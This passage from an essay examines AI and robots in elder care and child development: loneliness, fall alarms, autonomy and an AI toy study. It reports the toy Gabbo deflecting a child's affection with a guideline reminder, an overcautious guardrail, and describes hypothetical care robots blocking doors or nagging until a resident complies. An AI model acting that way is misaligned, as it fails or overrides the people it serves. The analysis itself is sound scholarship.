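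These effects are small, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), which could have distorted the comparison. Participants also knew what they were giving up. But some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, which is a believable mechanism. The same thing can happen in a care home, where conversation can be a by-product of a safety check. A sensor that does the check perfectly removes the reason for the conversation, even though nobody designed it to replace company.

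Evidence over longer periods is weaker. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using it more intensively at that point spent less time with people and had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as displacement, but they measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so loneliness could equally have led people to the chatbot.

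### Is care more than its results?

Suppose a perfect trial found that residents with a machine were as safe and cheerful as residents with a carer, and no lonelier. Some philosophers would say the residents with a machine might still be missing a relational good, something valuable that exists only between people, such as being known, or being cared for by someone who could have chosen not to.

Robert and Linda Sparrow made a well-known case for this in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). Their argument about deception runs roughly as follows:

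1. A robot does not care about anyone.
2. A companion robot comforts people largely because they feel that it cares about them.
3. The comfort therefore depends on a mistake.
4. People want to be loved, and not merely to believe that they are, so comfort based on this mistake does not give them what they want.
5. It is wrong to offer people such comfort as a substitute for real company.

They also predict that robots will reduce residents' human contact, whether or not the robots deceive anyone, because homes are under pressure to save money. They apply this even to cleaning robots, since a cleaner may be one of the few people a resident talks to all day. The Japanese staffing figures so far give this prediction little support, but the survey of room visits gives it some.

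The second premise is the most vulnerable. People cry at films without believing in the characters, and a resident can enjoy stroking a robotic seal that she knows is a toy. The students who chatted with Sam presumably knew it was a bot, and their mood still improved. The seal's softness may soothe someone with advanced dementia who has no belief about its feelings. The argument is much stronger against a device that tells a lonely man it missed him. Kirk and colleagues found that people on average still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but a month with the friendlier models raised belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single session had no such effect. So people who are not deceived at first may become deceived with use.

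The fourth premise is a claim about value, and someone who thinks well-being consists entirely of how life feels will reject it. Even a person who accepts it might prefer a comforting illusion to a miserable evening. In that case, the argument gives a reason to look for human company first, but not to take the robot away.

Shannon Vallor looked at the carer instead, in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011). Her argument has an Aristotelian basis:

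1. Virtues such as empathy and patience are habits, which people acquire and keep up by practice.
2. Looking after someone dependent is one of the main ways of practising them, because it confronts people with needs that they can't easily ignore.
3. If machines do enough of this work, people will get less practice.
4. People will then become worse at caring, which is a loss to them as well as to those who need care.

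A safety metric can't measure this loss, because it falls on the daughter who no longer helps her father or the young care worker who never learns to calm a frightened resident. But Vallor did not conclude that machines should stay out of care. A carer exhausted by too much caring can lose empathy, and a machine that takes on some of the work may help her keep it. Supporting the third premise would require evidence of how much practice a person needs, which nobody has collected over the necessary years. The effect also depends on which tasks machines take over, since hauling a mattress probably teaches less patience than feeding someone who eats slowly.

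Many people would also rather have a machine for certain things. Being washed by a stranger can feel humiliating even when the stranger is gentle, and a machine might then give the person more dignity. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 332 of 487 participants chose an AI partner over a human one. Sparrow and Sparrow can't dismiss such choices as mistakes without knowing why people made them. But the Korean survey is a reason not to generalise, since 31.7% of the older people in it worried about robots touching their bodies. A preference for the machine also means most when the resident turned down a person who was available.

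Defenders most often reply that machines free staff time for company. As in the 60-minute example, that depends on how the home uses the time, but it may need only a small part of it to make up for the lost contact. Suppose staff look in on a resident ten times a night, each check takes five minutes, and she is awake for two of them. A sensor that replaces the checks frees 50 minutes of staff time and takes away at most 10 minutes of company. If staff spend a fifth of the freed time with her during the day, she loses no contact and sleeps better.

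### Which tasks carers would hand over

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 people with healthcare experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile to watch videos of four robots and rate them. The averages below are out of 7.

| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
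|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Assisting with mobility | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Caregivers liked all four. They rated help with mobility highest but were least likely to expect to use it, perhaps because few of their workplaces could afford an exoskeleton. In written answers, they hoped for lighter workloads and more independence for patients, and worried about reliability, human oversight and jobs. Watching a short video is very different from relying on a machine during a night shift, and Wright's care workers might also have rated the lifting robot highly before they had to move it around at work.

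None of the four robots keeps people company, bathes them or feeds them, so the ratings can't show where caregivers would refuse robots. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review which found that nursing staff were more open to robots for indirect or physically demanding work, and more worried about using them for bathing, feeding, companionship and emotional support. The Korean findings fit this pattern. Among 115 nursing home workers, moving people was the heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, and the area where they most wanted machines. Carers would apparently give machines the physically demanding work and keep the intimate care themselves. Some residents would choose differently, particularly about washing, and the choice affects their bodies.

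### What a home could measure

The easiest measure to start with is minutes of human contact. Observers can estimate these without following residents all day, by sampling random moments and noting whether each resident is with somebody and whether they are talking. It helps to record conversation during tasks such as dressing separately, because that conversation disappears when a machine takes over the task.

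Minutes alone would miss a change like the one that may have happened in Japan, where the same hours could come from more people. Health researchers measure continuity with an index that gives the chance that two visits picked at random were by the same carer. If a resident has *N* visits in a week and carer *i* makes *nᵢ* of them,

continuity = (Σ*nᵢ*² − *N*) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

If four carers share 20 visits equally, continuity is (100 − 20) / 380, or 0.21. If ten carers share them equally, it is (40 − 20) / 380, or 0.05. The resident has as much company as before, but rarely sees the same carer twice in a row. Homes could calculate continuity from visit logs they may already keep.

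Being known is harder to measure, but a researcher could ask carers what a resident used to do for a living, what frightens her and what she likes to be called, then check the answers with her or her family. However, a chatbot with a good memory could also answer these questions correctly. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that remembered their earlier conversations. These participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, while the others rated theirs at 33.0, but their emotional and social health was no better. Storing facts about someone is evidently not enough to produce the benefits people get from being known, at least within a month.

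No test can settle whether care is valuable in itself because it comes from someone who could have chosen not to give it. If Sparrow and Sparrow are right, a resident who wrongly believes that her robot loves her is missing something, but she will answer a loneliness questionnaire just as she would if the robot did love her. The most a home can do is ask people, while they can still judge, which kind of care they would want if both felt the same. Their answers would not show whether Sparrow and Sparrow are right, but the home could use them to decide which kind of care it should try hardest to keep.

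## Autonomy and the counting of falls

Asking a resident which kind of care she prefers does her little good if she can't act on the answer. Whether she can depends on her autonomy, which has four parts:

- Freedom from interference: nobody stops her from doing what she wants, or makes her do what she doesn't want.
- The ability to decide: she understands her options and their likely results well enough to choose between them.
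- The ability to carry out a decision: she has the strength, skill and means to do what she has chosen.
- Support: other people and her surroundings provide whatever help she needs to choose, to act and to be left alone.

*Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* defines autonomy in terms of non-interference, decision and execution. The distinction between deciding and executing goes back to the ethicist Bart Collopy, who in 1988 described six such distinctions that cause problems in long-term care. Health Care Ethics USA applies it to frail patients who can make decisions but lack what Collopy called "executional capacity". For example, a man who thinks clearly but is too weak to walk far may decide to spend the afternoon in the garden. If nobody takes him, he has to stay indoors, even though nobody has interfered with him.

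Staff who ignore the distinction may see that he can't dress himself and assume that he can't choose his clothes. Or they may ask what he wants, write it down and believe they have respected his autonomy, although he never gets what he asked for.

### A walk at two in the morning

Dementia makes the definitions harder to apply. Imagine an unsteady 84-year-old resident with moderate dementia. She ran a bakery for forty years, and at two in the morning, when she used to start work, she gets up and wants to walk along the corridor. She knows she wants to walk, but she can't keep in mind that she might fall, or say what a broken hip would mean for her.

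If autonomy means making rational choices independently, the baker has very little of it, and the home needn't worry about taking it away. *The meaning of “total pain” in the context of living and dying* describes this view as dominant in healthcare and points out that it excludes people with dementia. Relational autonomy is the alternative view that a person's capacity to direct her life depends partly on the people and conditions around her. For the baker, these include whether her walking frame is within reach, the corridor is lit and the night carer knows about the bakery. A review of residents' own views, *Older people’s perceived autonomy in residential care*, likewise found that their autonomy was closely tied to relatives, staff practices and the building.

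One risk of relational autonomy is that people who help someone decide can start deciding for her. A son who says he knows what his mother wants may mainly want her safe in bed. *Self-worth systems in aging societies* takes the middle position that older people may need help but their preferences and histories should still shape their care.

The home has several ways to respond when she gets up:

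| Response | Interference | Help with walking | Probable effect on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the bed rails | High | None | Unclear, as she may climb over |
| Sensor calls a carer, who leads her back to bed | High | None | Fewer, if the carer arrives in time |
| Sensor calls a carer, who walks with her | Low | Yes | Fewer, if the carer arrives in time |
| Leave her alone | None | None | More |

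The two middle rows use the same sensor and could easily produce the same fall rate, even though she is repeatedly sent back to bed during the night in one and gets her walk in the other.

### Belts, rails and alarms

The fall rate shaped human care long before anyone sold AI to care homes. Staff tied people to beds and chairs to stop them falling, although *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints* (Shorr, Staggs and colleagues, 2019) reports no evidence that restraints prevent falls. Restraints can cause agitation, delirium, pressure sores, loss of strength, strangulation and death. In the American hospital units studied, 4% of falls in July 2006 happened to patients in restraints. In a survey that October, only 1.6% of patients were restrained. Patients in restraints still fell, but these figures don't show that restraints cause falls, because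 staff probably restrained the patients most likely to fall.

A 1987 US law discouraged restraint in nursing homes, and many homes turned to alarms as a safer alternative. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these alarms. The most common device is a pressure pad that sounds when someone gets up from a bed or chair. In one nursing home, 75% of residents had an alarm before staff began removing the devices. By 2017, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, regarded alarms as a form of passive restraint because residents felt less free to move.

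An alarm may act as a restraint even though it doesn't hold anybody down, because a resident who sets off a loud noise whenever she shifts her weight may learn to keep still. In one study that Stephen and colleagues cite, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a restraint, compared with 21% of staff. In a Dutch study, only 18% of staff did, and staff there used alarms in addition to the physical restraints that alarms were supposed to replace.

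Survey respondents mostly rate alarms as comfortable and unobtrusive, but in interviews more patients describe feeling offended, restricted or watched than reassured. Others set the alarm off deliberately to make a nurse come faster. The nursing-home research includes almost nothing from residents themselves, so nobody knows how common these reactions are there.

### When Medicare stopped paying for falls

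In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals the extra cost of treating eight complications it considered reasonably preventable, including serious injuries from falls. Until then, a hospital could bill at a higher rate if a patient broke a hip on the ward. The penalty was modest, but it gave hospitals a financial reason to prevent falls and none to keep patients walking. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about this kind of incentive. Inouye, Brown and Tinetti (2009) raised concerns about the policy within a year, in *Medicare nonpayment, hospital falls, and unintended consequences*.

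Shorr and colleagues followed 2,862 nursing units in 734 hospitals from 2006 to 2015. The share of patients in restraints fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, despite fears that hospitals would tie more patients down, but it fell more slowly after the rule than before. Falls dropped from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient days, and falls with injury from 1.0 to 0.6. Falls declined by about 1.5% a year before the rule and about 3.7% a year after it. The rule applied to every hospital at once, so the study had no control group, and other changes in those years may explain the difference.

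*Impact of the CMS no-pay policy on hospital-acquired fall prevention* (Fehlberg, Lucero and colleagues, 2017) examined records from four hospitals and found that the odds of a nurse using a bed alarm more than doubled after the policy took effect. Restraint use was already a measure of hospital quality, so staff had a reason to avoid restraints, but they had no such reason to avoid alarms.

In 2017 Matthew Growdon, Ronald Shorr and Sharon Inouye argued that the effort to prevent falls was harming patients by keeping them still. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

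1. Hospitals lose money and reputation when patients fall, but not when patients stay in bed.
2. Staff therefore discourage patients from getting up.
3. Patients who stay in bed lose strength, and are more likely to decline and return to hospital after discharge.
4. There is little proof that restricting movement prevents falls, and weaker patients may fall more later.
5. Medicare should therefore also measure whether hospitals help patients to move, for example through supervised walks.

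Interviews provide some support for the second step. In *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults*, staff said fear of repercussions for falls made them cautious about encouraging independence, and some patients felt they needed permission to go to the toilet. But the best-known figure, that hospital patients spend over 95% of their time in bed, is an estimate from 2009. Patients presumably spent most of their time in bed before the Medicare rule too, so the rule can hardly be the main cause.

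The third step is medically plausible, but some of the evidence is weak. KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* reports that older patients who walk just 275 steps a day in hospital have lower readmission rates, but patients who can walk that much are also healthier to begin with. A more useful study looked at the sites of a programme in which staff and volunteers help older patients walk. Nobody reported a fall during those walks, which is some evidence that hospitals can let patients move without accepting more falls, provided somebody goes with them.

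### What happened when hospitals tested the alarms

Shorr had tested bed alarms in a trial published in 2012. It paired 16 nursing units in one American hospital by their earlier fall rates and randomly chose one unit in each pair to receive training and technical support that encouraged alarm use. The other units had alarms but no encouragement to use them. The trial covered 27,672 patients over 18 months.

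The encouragement increased alarm use. The chosen units used alarms on 64.4 of every 1,000 patient days, and the others on 1.8. But falls did not decrease. The risk ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), meaning slightly more falls with the alarms. Injuries and the use of restraints did not differ between the two groups of units.

That is good evidence against a large benefit to whole wards, but weaker evidence about the patients who had alarms. Even in the chosen units, alarms were in use on only about 6% of patient days. Suppose the patients with alarms would have had a fifth of all falls without them, and the alarms prevented half of those. The ward's total would drop by 10%, for a risk ratio of 0.90, which is inside the confidence interval. However, *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) notes that no randomised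 trial of alarms on their own had found a significant effect on falls.

The delay between alarm and response may explain why. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observations in which 52% of alarms were false, and a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. An unsteady person can stand up and fall in far less time.

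Pu and colleagues then tested taking alarms away, which hardly anyone has done with a safety device. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual alarms and switched, in a random order, to using few alarms or none. The trial tested for non-inferiority, allowing a margin of two extra falls per 1,000 bed days. Wards that cut down had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit, at 2.00, only just met the margin. Wards that tried to eliminate alarms had an estimated 0.90 more, but the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not show that removing every alarm was acceptable. Patients on those wards said that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

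The margin is open to question. On a full ward of 30 beds, it allows about two extra falls a month, which is a lot compared with the rate of 3.0 per 1,000 days in Shorr's American units. A committee of managers and clinicians chose it by majority vote, weighing falls against costs and effects such as lost sleep, and patients might have chosen differently. Many wards also failed to keep to their assigned level of alarm use, which makes a non-inferiority result easier to get. Still, the trial put a limit on the number of falls that quieter nights might cause, which a fall rate alone can't do.

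### AI that detects falls

Newer systems use cameras, radar or wearable sensors, with software meant to distinguish falls from ordinary movement. In *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found only 13 studies relevant to people with dementia. Six tested the technology solely on healthy adults, who simulated falls or the movements of people with dementia. Accuracy in such tests often reached 95% to 100%, but volunteers know they are about to fall, which affects how they move.

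Tests on real residents are small. In one nursing home, 13 residents had a radar device and 13 did not. Over three months, the device detected the only fall in its group. Two people fell in the other group, and staff found out only later. Khanna and colleagues also include Wright and Singh's uncontrolled study of Oxevision, in which night-time falls dropped by 48%.

*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison. It tested AI radar against an ordinary pressure mat beside the bed in a Basel hospital unit for people with delirium, a sudden state of confusion. The 119 patients went to whichever room was free, so allocation was not random. Patients fell on leaving the bed 22.6 times per 1,000 patient days with the mat (17 falls) and 11.5 times with the radar (12 falls). The adjusted odds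 ratio was 3.76, with a confidence interval from 1.25 to 11.27. The radar may well be better than the mat, but with so few falls it is hard to say by how much. The study also had no group without a device, so it can't show that either device was better than none.

After bed-exit warnings, nurses spent a median of 16.3 minutes a day with patients in the radar rooms, compared with 23.2 in the mat rooms. Eichenbrenner and colleagues count the difference as reduced workload, which it may be if the nurses had been answering false alarms. It may also mean that a frightened patient had about seven minutes less company a day. The radar still gave nearly ten warnings per patient per day, and their effect on a patient's autonomy depended on whether the nurse helped her go where she was going.

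The Basel system gives a warning when a patient starts to leave the bed and an alarm when somebody has fallen. These two functions affect freedom very differently. The bed-exit warning makes getting up a problem in itself, whereas the fall detector lets the baker walk and calls for help if she falls. It won't prevent the fall, but it can save her from lying on the floor for hours. A home that values her freedom might therefore prefer the detector, even though the bed-exit warning is more likely to improve the fall rate.

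A detector can also raise the number of falls a home records while residents fall less often. Jones, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia*, note that staff miss many falls and under-report them. Suppose residents have 100 falls a year and staff record 60. The home installs a detector that catches 95% of falls, and with its help the true number drops to 80. The home now records 76 falls, a 27% increase, so the detector's maker could fairly object to being judged on recorded falls.

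The number of falls recorded also depends on how a fall is defined. The database that Shorr and colleagues used counts any unplanned descent to the floor, even if the patient lands on a mat or a nurse lowers her gently. A carer who walks with the baker and catches her when she stumbles may therefore add a fall to the record that a carer who keeps her in bed would avoid.

### The dignity of risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued that overprotecting them denied them a normal part of life, which he called the dignity of risk. Other adults can ski, drink and make unwise marriages without having to show that these choices are safe. Forbidding someone an ordinary risk merely because it is a risk treats her as less than an adult. *Dignity of Risk Attuned Care* (Murray and Durette, 2025) applies the idea to older people, who can be helped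 to take reasonable risks that fit their values.

Few staff seem to have learned about dignity of risk. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, collected more than 600 surveys from health workers in Nova Scotia. Most respondents knew little or nothing about the concept, though most thought it was at least moderately important. They named a fixation on safety, paternalism, ageism and fear of liability as obstacles.

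One objection is that dignity of risk assumes a person has chosen the risk, and the baker can't choose a risk she doesn't understand. That is a good reason not to treat her walk as an informed decision, but she hasn't given informed consent to being kept in bed either. Staff can look for other evidence, such as what she used to say about safety and independence, whether she is calmer after a walk or after someone leads her back to bed, and her distress at being stopped, even if she can't explain it.

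Another objection is that a broken hip limits autonomy more than a bed alarm does. Someone who can no longer stand cannot carry out most of her decisions. Even a fall without injury can start a decline. *Robots in Nursing Homes* describes how residents become afraid of falling and do less, which makes them weaker and more isolated. So preventing falls can protect autonomy as well as limit it.

This objection deserves more weight when the risk is larger. Shorr and colleagues report that about 2% of hospital falls involve a fracture. At that rate, if some 350 nightly walks a year cause the baker one extra fall, they add about 2 percentage points to her yearly risk of breaking a bone. If they cause three extra falls, and her bones are fragile enough that 5% of her falls end in a fracture, the added risk is about 14 points. Many people would accept the first risk for something they loved doing,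 but far fewer would accept the second. People with dementia tend to suffer worse injuries, so 2% may be too low for her. Staff need an estimate of her own risk, and the home's overall fall rate is only a rough starting point.

A home could also abuse the phrase by leaving her to wander alone, with no night carer to walk beside her, and calling it dignity. Perske's argument is a reason to support people in taking risks, and a home that withdraws staff removes that support. Technology can help if staff are there too. Khanna and colleagues describe a study of a small Australian dementia home with radar sensors, which found that the technology supported residents' choice and dignity of risk. The researchers interviewed seven staff, five relatives and only two people with dementia, so the finding mostly reflects other people's opinions of the residents' freedom.

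### How a robot can restrict someone without hurting her

In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey listed loss of personal liberty among the ethical risks of care robots. A robot can restrict a person in at least four ways that would never appear in an injury count.

A care robot can stop a woman from going out by standing in the doorway or keeping the door locked. Its assessment that the ground is icy may be correct, but a neighbour who thought the same would have to persuade her to stay inside.

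A human carer who reminds a man to take his tablets eventually sees that he means no, or gets tired of asking, but a robot can keep asking every ten minutes until he gives in. The record will show only that he took his medication.

A home monitoring device can report to relatives. A woman who knows that her daughter will hear about each missed meal may eat to avoid a phone call, or stop having a friend round for whisky. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* cites research in which carers saw more benefit in home technology than older people did. Families often choose and set up these devices, so the person who wants the reports may also be the one who decides to have them sent.

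The person being monitored may also be unable to switch the device off. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible controls for consent and muting, and simple ways to pause or reset a device. Collopy's distinction applies here too, because a frail man may have the right to turn off a ceiling sensor but be unable to reach it, and a woman with dementia may forget that the button exists. They need a carer who will switch the device off when asked and who won't get into trouble for it.

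The same devices can increase autonomy, above all by letting someone stay in her own home. Brian Marquis's robot in New Hampshire reminds him to eat and drink, which could count as nagging, but it also helps his wife keep looking after him at home. In a care home, other people would decide when he got up, what he ate and who slept next door. Some quality-of-life questionnaires give weight to control over daily life for this reason. An older person might sensibly accept a monitor in her kitchen if it lets her stay at home. This is fair only if she would otherwise have to move, and if she can later give up the monitor without losing her other help. As with cameras on psychiatric wards, agreement means little if the person had no practical way to refuse.

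### Twenty-three people and a robot escort

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed in 2014 that designers of home robots for older people should put autonomy above safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They later tested the idea in focus groups with older people and carers. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports that participants agreed with this order except where safety was at risk, which is a large exception for people who fall often.

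Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed 23 people at one home for older people about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Participants first answered open questions, then picked the three most important values for each task from 14 cards. Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, while autonomy ranked much lower.

The study's design probably explains much of the gap. The robot's main job was to walk frail people along corridors, so every group worried about falls, while autonomy became an issue mainly when a resident refused to go or wanted to return alone. Only five of the 23 participants were residents, compared with 13 carers and therapists. The researchers also counted individuality, privacy, respect and perceived control separately from autonomy, although each covers part of what a resident might mean by running her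 own life. Residents, for example, connected respect with having others accept their decisions.

People could mention a value less often and still give it as much weight. Staff and relatives wanted the robot to encourage a reluctant resident, but every group agreed that her refusal should be final. One therapist said that staff try at least twice and judge from the person's reaction whether to say more. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise those nuances. A robot that can't recognise them will either give up too soon or nag the resident.

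Returning alone was more contentious. Some residents wanted to do it, one so as not to "burden" the robot. A carer objected that some residents can't judge the danger, and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. Zhong and Schmiedel advise designers to look for solutions that keep residents safe and preserve their sense of independence. But a resident can feel independent without being so. A robot that follows a few metres behind and calls a carer if she stumbles lets her choose her own way back. One that steers her to her room with friendly conversation may leave her feeling just as independent, even though it chooses the way.

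## Child development and devices that keep children company

A device might affect abilities that a young child is still acquiring, whereas an old woman whose care home stops her walks loses something she already had. A developmental effect is a lasting change in how a child acquires an ability or habit, such as vocabulary, attention or going to an adult when upset. Parents can see immediate effects the same afternoon, such as whether a toy soothes or bores a child.

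The evidence a company has at a product's launch usually misses developmental effects, partly because they appear late. Suppose one child learns ten new words a week, while another, who spends more time with a device and less with adults, learns nine. After a four-week test the gap is four words, too few for a parent to notice, but after two years it is 104. The effect may also depend on the child's age and the amount of use, so an hour a day might matter at eighteen months but not at eight years.

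There is also no incident to report when a child's development is delayed. A hospital can record the date a child swallowed a battery, but if a child is slow to learn to take turns in conversation, nobody can say when the problem began or how she would have developed without the device. Benefits are just as easy to miss for the same reason, since a toy that taught a child one extra word a week would look useless after a month.

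### Fed, clothed and falling behind

In 1945 the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in two institutions. In a prison nursery, mothers looked after their own babies. In a foundling home, babies had good food, medical care and strict hygiene, but each nurse cared for about eight of them. The foundlings' average developmental score fell from 124 in their first months to 72 by the end of the first year, while the average in the prison nursery stayed slightly above 100. Spitz later reported that 34 of 91 children in the foundling home had died within two years.

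The psychologist Samuel Pinneau pointed out in 1955 that much of the decline in scores happened before the babies were separated from their mothers, and that Spitz had not tested the same babies throughout. The two groups also came from different family backgrounds. Spitz's figures are a reason to suspect that babies need more than hygiene and food, but they can't prove it.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provided much stronger evidence by assigning children at random. When it began in 2001, Romania kept tens of thousands of children in institutions and had hardly any foster care. *The long road home*, by Against Child Trafficking, describes older children there who had food, clothes and medical attention but sat alone while their caregivers watched television. Researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, placed half of them with foster families whom the project paid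 and supported, and left the other half in care as usual. They did not stop children in the second group from moving to families later. They also followed a group of Bucharest children who had always lived with their parents.

According to *Cognitive recovery in socially deprived young children* (2007), children who had stayed in institutions had an average IQ of about 73 at 54 months, compared with about 81 for those in foster care and 109 for children raised by their own families. Children who moved to foster care earlier also scored higher. At 42 months, those who had moved before they were 18 months old averaged 94, and those who had moved after 30 months averaged 80.

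The project also assessed attachment. A securely attached child turns to a particular adult for comfort and explores more confidently when that adult is near. At 42 months, 49% of the foster children were securely attached, compared with 18% of those in care as usual and 65% of those who had always lived with their families.

Fox, Zeanah and their co-authors found that the gap in IQ lasted to age 18, when the foster care group scored 9 points higher, or 0.6 standard deviations. This probably understates the benefit of foster care, because many children in the institutional care group had also moved to families by then. The project still counted them in that group, because excluding them would have undone the randomisation. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* took the same approach when combining nearly 20 years of results.

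The researchers also tested possible explanations for the differences in IQ. Somers reports for the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center that they examined height, weight, head size, motor development, a stress hormone, quality of caregiving and attachment security, and found evidence for the last two. An inspector could have recorded the children's height and weight without learning much about why their IQs differed. Many of the children were small for their age, so the institutions had not met all their physical needs, but food and medical care were clearly not enough for normal development.

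### From an institution to an hour a day

A talking toy differs greatly from a Romanian institution, mainly because it leaves the child with her parents, whereas the institution replaced them with staff who worked in shifts and had a dozen or more children to look after. The toy also takes up much less of the child's time. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day and plays with a toy for one of them spends 7 of her 84 waking hours a week with it, while a child in an institution spent all 84 there.

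The Bucharest project's result does not imply that a child who loses a twelfth of the hours of attention would lose a twelfth as many IQ points. Development may need a certain amount of attention and gain little from more, in which case a child with attentive parents could lose the hour without harm. The project shows that development can fail even when somebody attends to a child's physical needs, but it provides no evidence that any toy causes such a failure. Whether a toy does so depends on what the child would otherwise have done with the hour.

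### The talk a toy replaces

In 2016 Anna Sosa, a speech researcher, published a study of how toys affect the way parents talk to babies. Twenty-six parents played at home with their babies, aged 10 to 16 months, using board books, ordinary toys such as wooden puzzles, and electronic toys such as a talking farm. A recorder on the baby counted the words. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with the electronic toys, 56 with the ordinary toys and 67 with the books. Babies also made fewer sounds with the electronic toys than with the books.

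Every family used all three kinds of toy, so differences between talkative and quiet parents can't explain the result. But the sample was small, most of the parents were white and well educated, and the study did not test whether the babies' language suffered. The electronic toys also played fixed recordings, whereas modern chatbot toys are made for older children and respond to what they say.

Sosa's figures can still give a rough idea of how many adult words a child might lose in an hour with a talking toy.

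| With the toy | Without the toy | Adult words lost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Parent plays too | Parent and child play with ordinary toys | About 960 |
| Parent leaves the room | Parent and child play with ordinary toys | About 3,300 |
| Parent leaves the room | Child watches television alone | 0 |

The same toy can therefore reduce the number of words a child hears by thousands, or not at all. A loss of 960 words is also fairly small for a child who hears ten or fifteen thousand a day.

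In 2024 Mary Brushe and colleagues reported similar results from 220 Australian families whose young children had worn recorders for a day at a time. At age three, each extra minute of screen time was associated with about seven fewer adult words and one fewer conversational exchange. The study was observational, so parents who were already talking less, perhaps because they were ill or working, may have turned the screen on. Makers of AI toys often advertise them as screen-free, and a toy that replaces a tablet may not reduce a child's conversation with adults at all.

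Children can also benefit from talking with a machine. Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from an adult or a conversational program, with or without questions along the way. The questions helped children understand the story whether a person or the program asked them. This is good evidence that a program can do one well-defined part of an adult's job, at least for the length of a story. It doesn't show that children would learn as much if the program replaced most of the reading their parents do with them.

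### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

*Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that companies sold an estimated 22 million toys containing AI in 2025. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, from the University of Cambridge, searched four databases for research on generative AI toys for children aged five and under. Only seven of the 346 results qualified, and they contained little or no evidence about education, development or mental health. All seven dated from 2019 to 2022, before most of today's AI toys existed.

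Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, who led the Cambridge project, then studied children using one of the new toys. University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they surveyed people who work with young children, held focus groups and workshops, and filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio that can hold a conversation. According to AcademicJobs, the children were three to five years old, lived in disadvantaged areas of London, and played for 6 to 15 minutes. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, using drawing to help the children.

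The children liked Gabbo. They hugged and kissed it, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek. But when a five-year-old said she loved it, the toy reminded her to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines". When a three-year-old said he was sad, it told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's, which made it hard for families to play with it together.

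Pretend play went badly too. When a child offered Gabbo an imaginary present, the toy said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Another child said it was time for the toy to go to sleep, and Gabbo explained that it did not sleep. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the paper on these sessions, concludes that children wanted to pretend and to include other people, and that the toy struggled with both.

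These failures have different causes. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) reports that Gabbo misheard "I'm sad" as "you're sad", so better speech recognition might have produced a kinder answer. The reply about guidelines came from a guardrail, a rule meant to keep the conversation safe. Gibson called it perhaps "an instance of overcompensation" and thought the toy could instead say it was only a toy and didn't have feelings like the child's, then invite a hug. She added that researchers would need to test such a reply with families.

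The study cannot show a developmental effect, because each child played with Gabbo for at most 15 minutes and the researchers did not compare it with another toy or an adult. For a clumsy answer to lead to lasting harm, a child would have to confide in the toy often, get little comfort elsewhere, and learn from this that feelings are not worth mentioning. Goodacre has a similar worry, that a child who tells the toy she is sad may not tell an adult. But tired parents sometimes brush off sad children too, and most children cope. The researchers call for studies that follow children over time.

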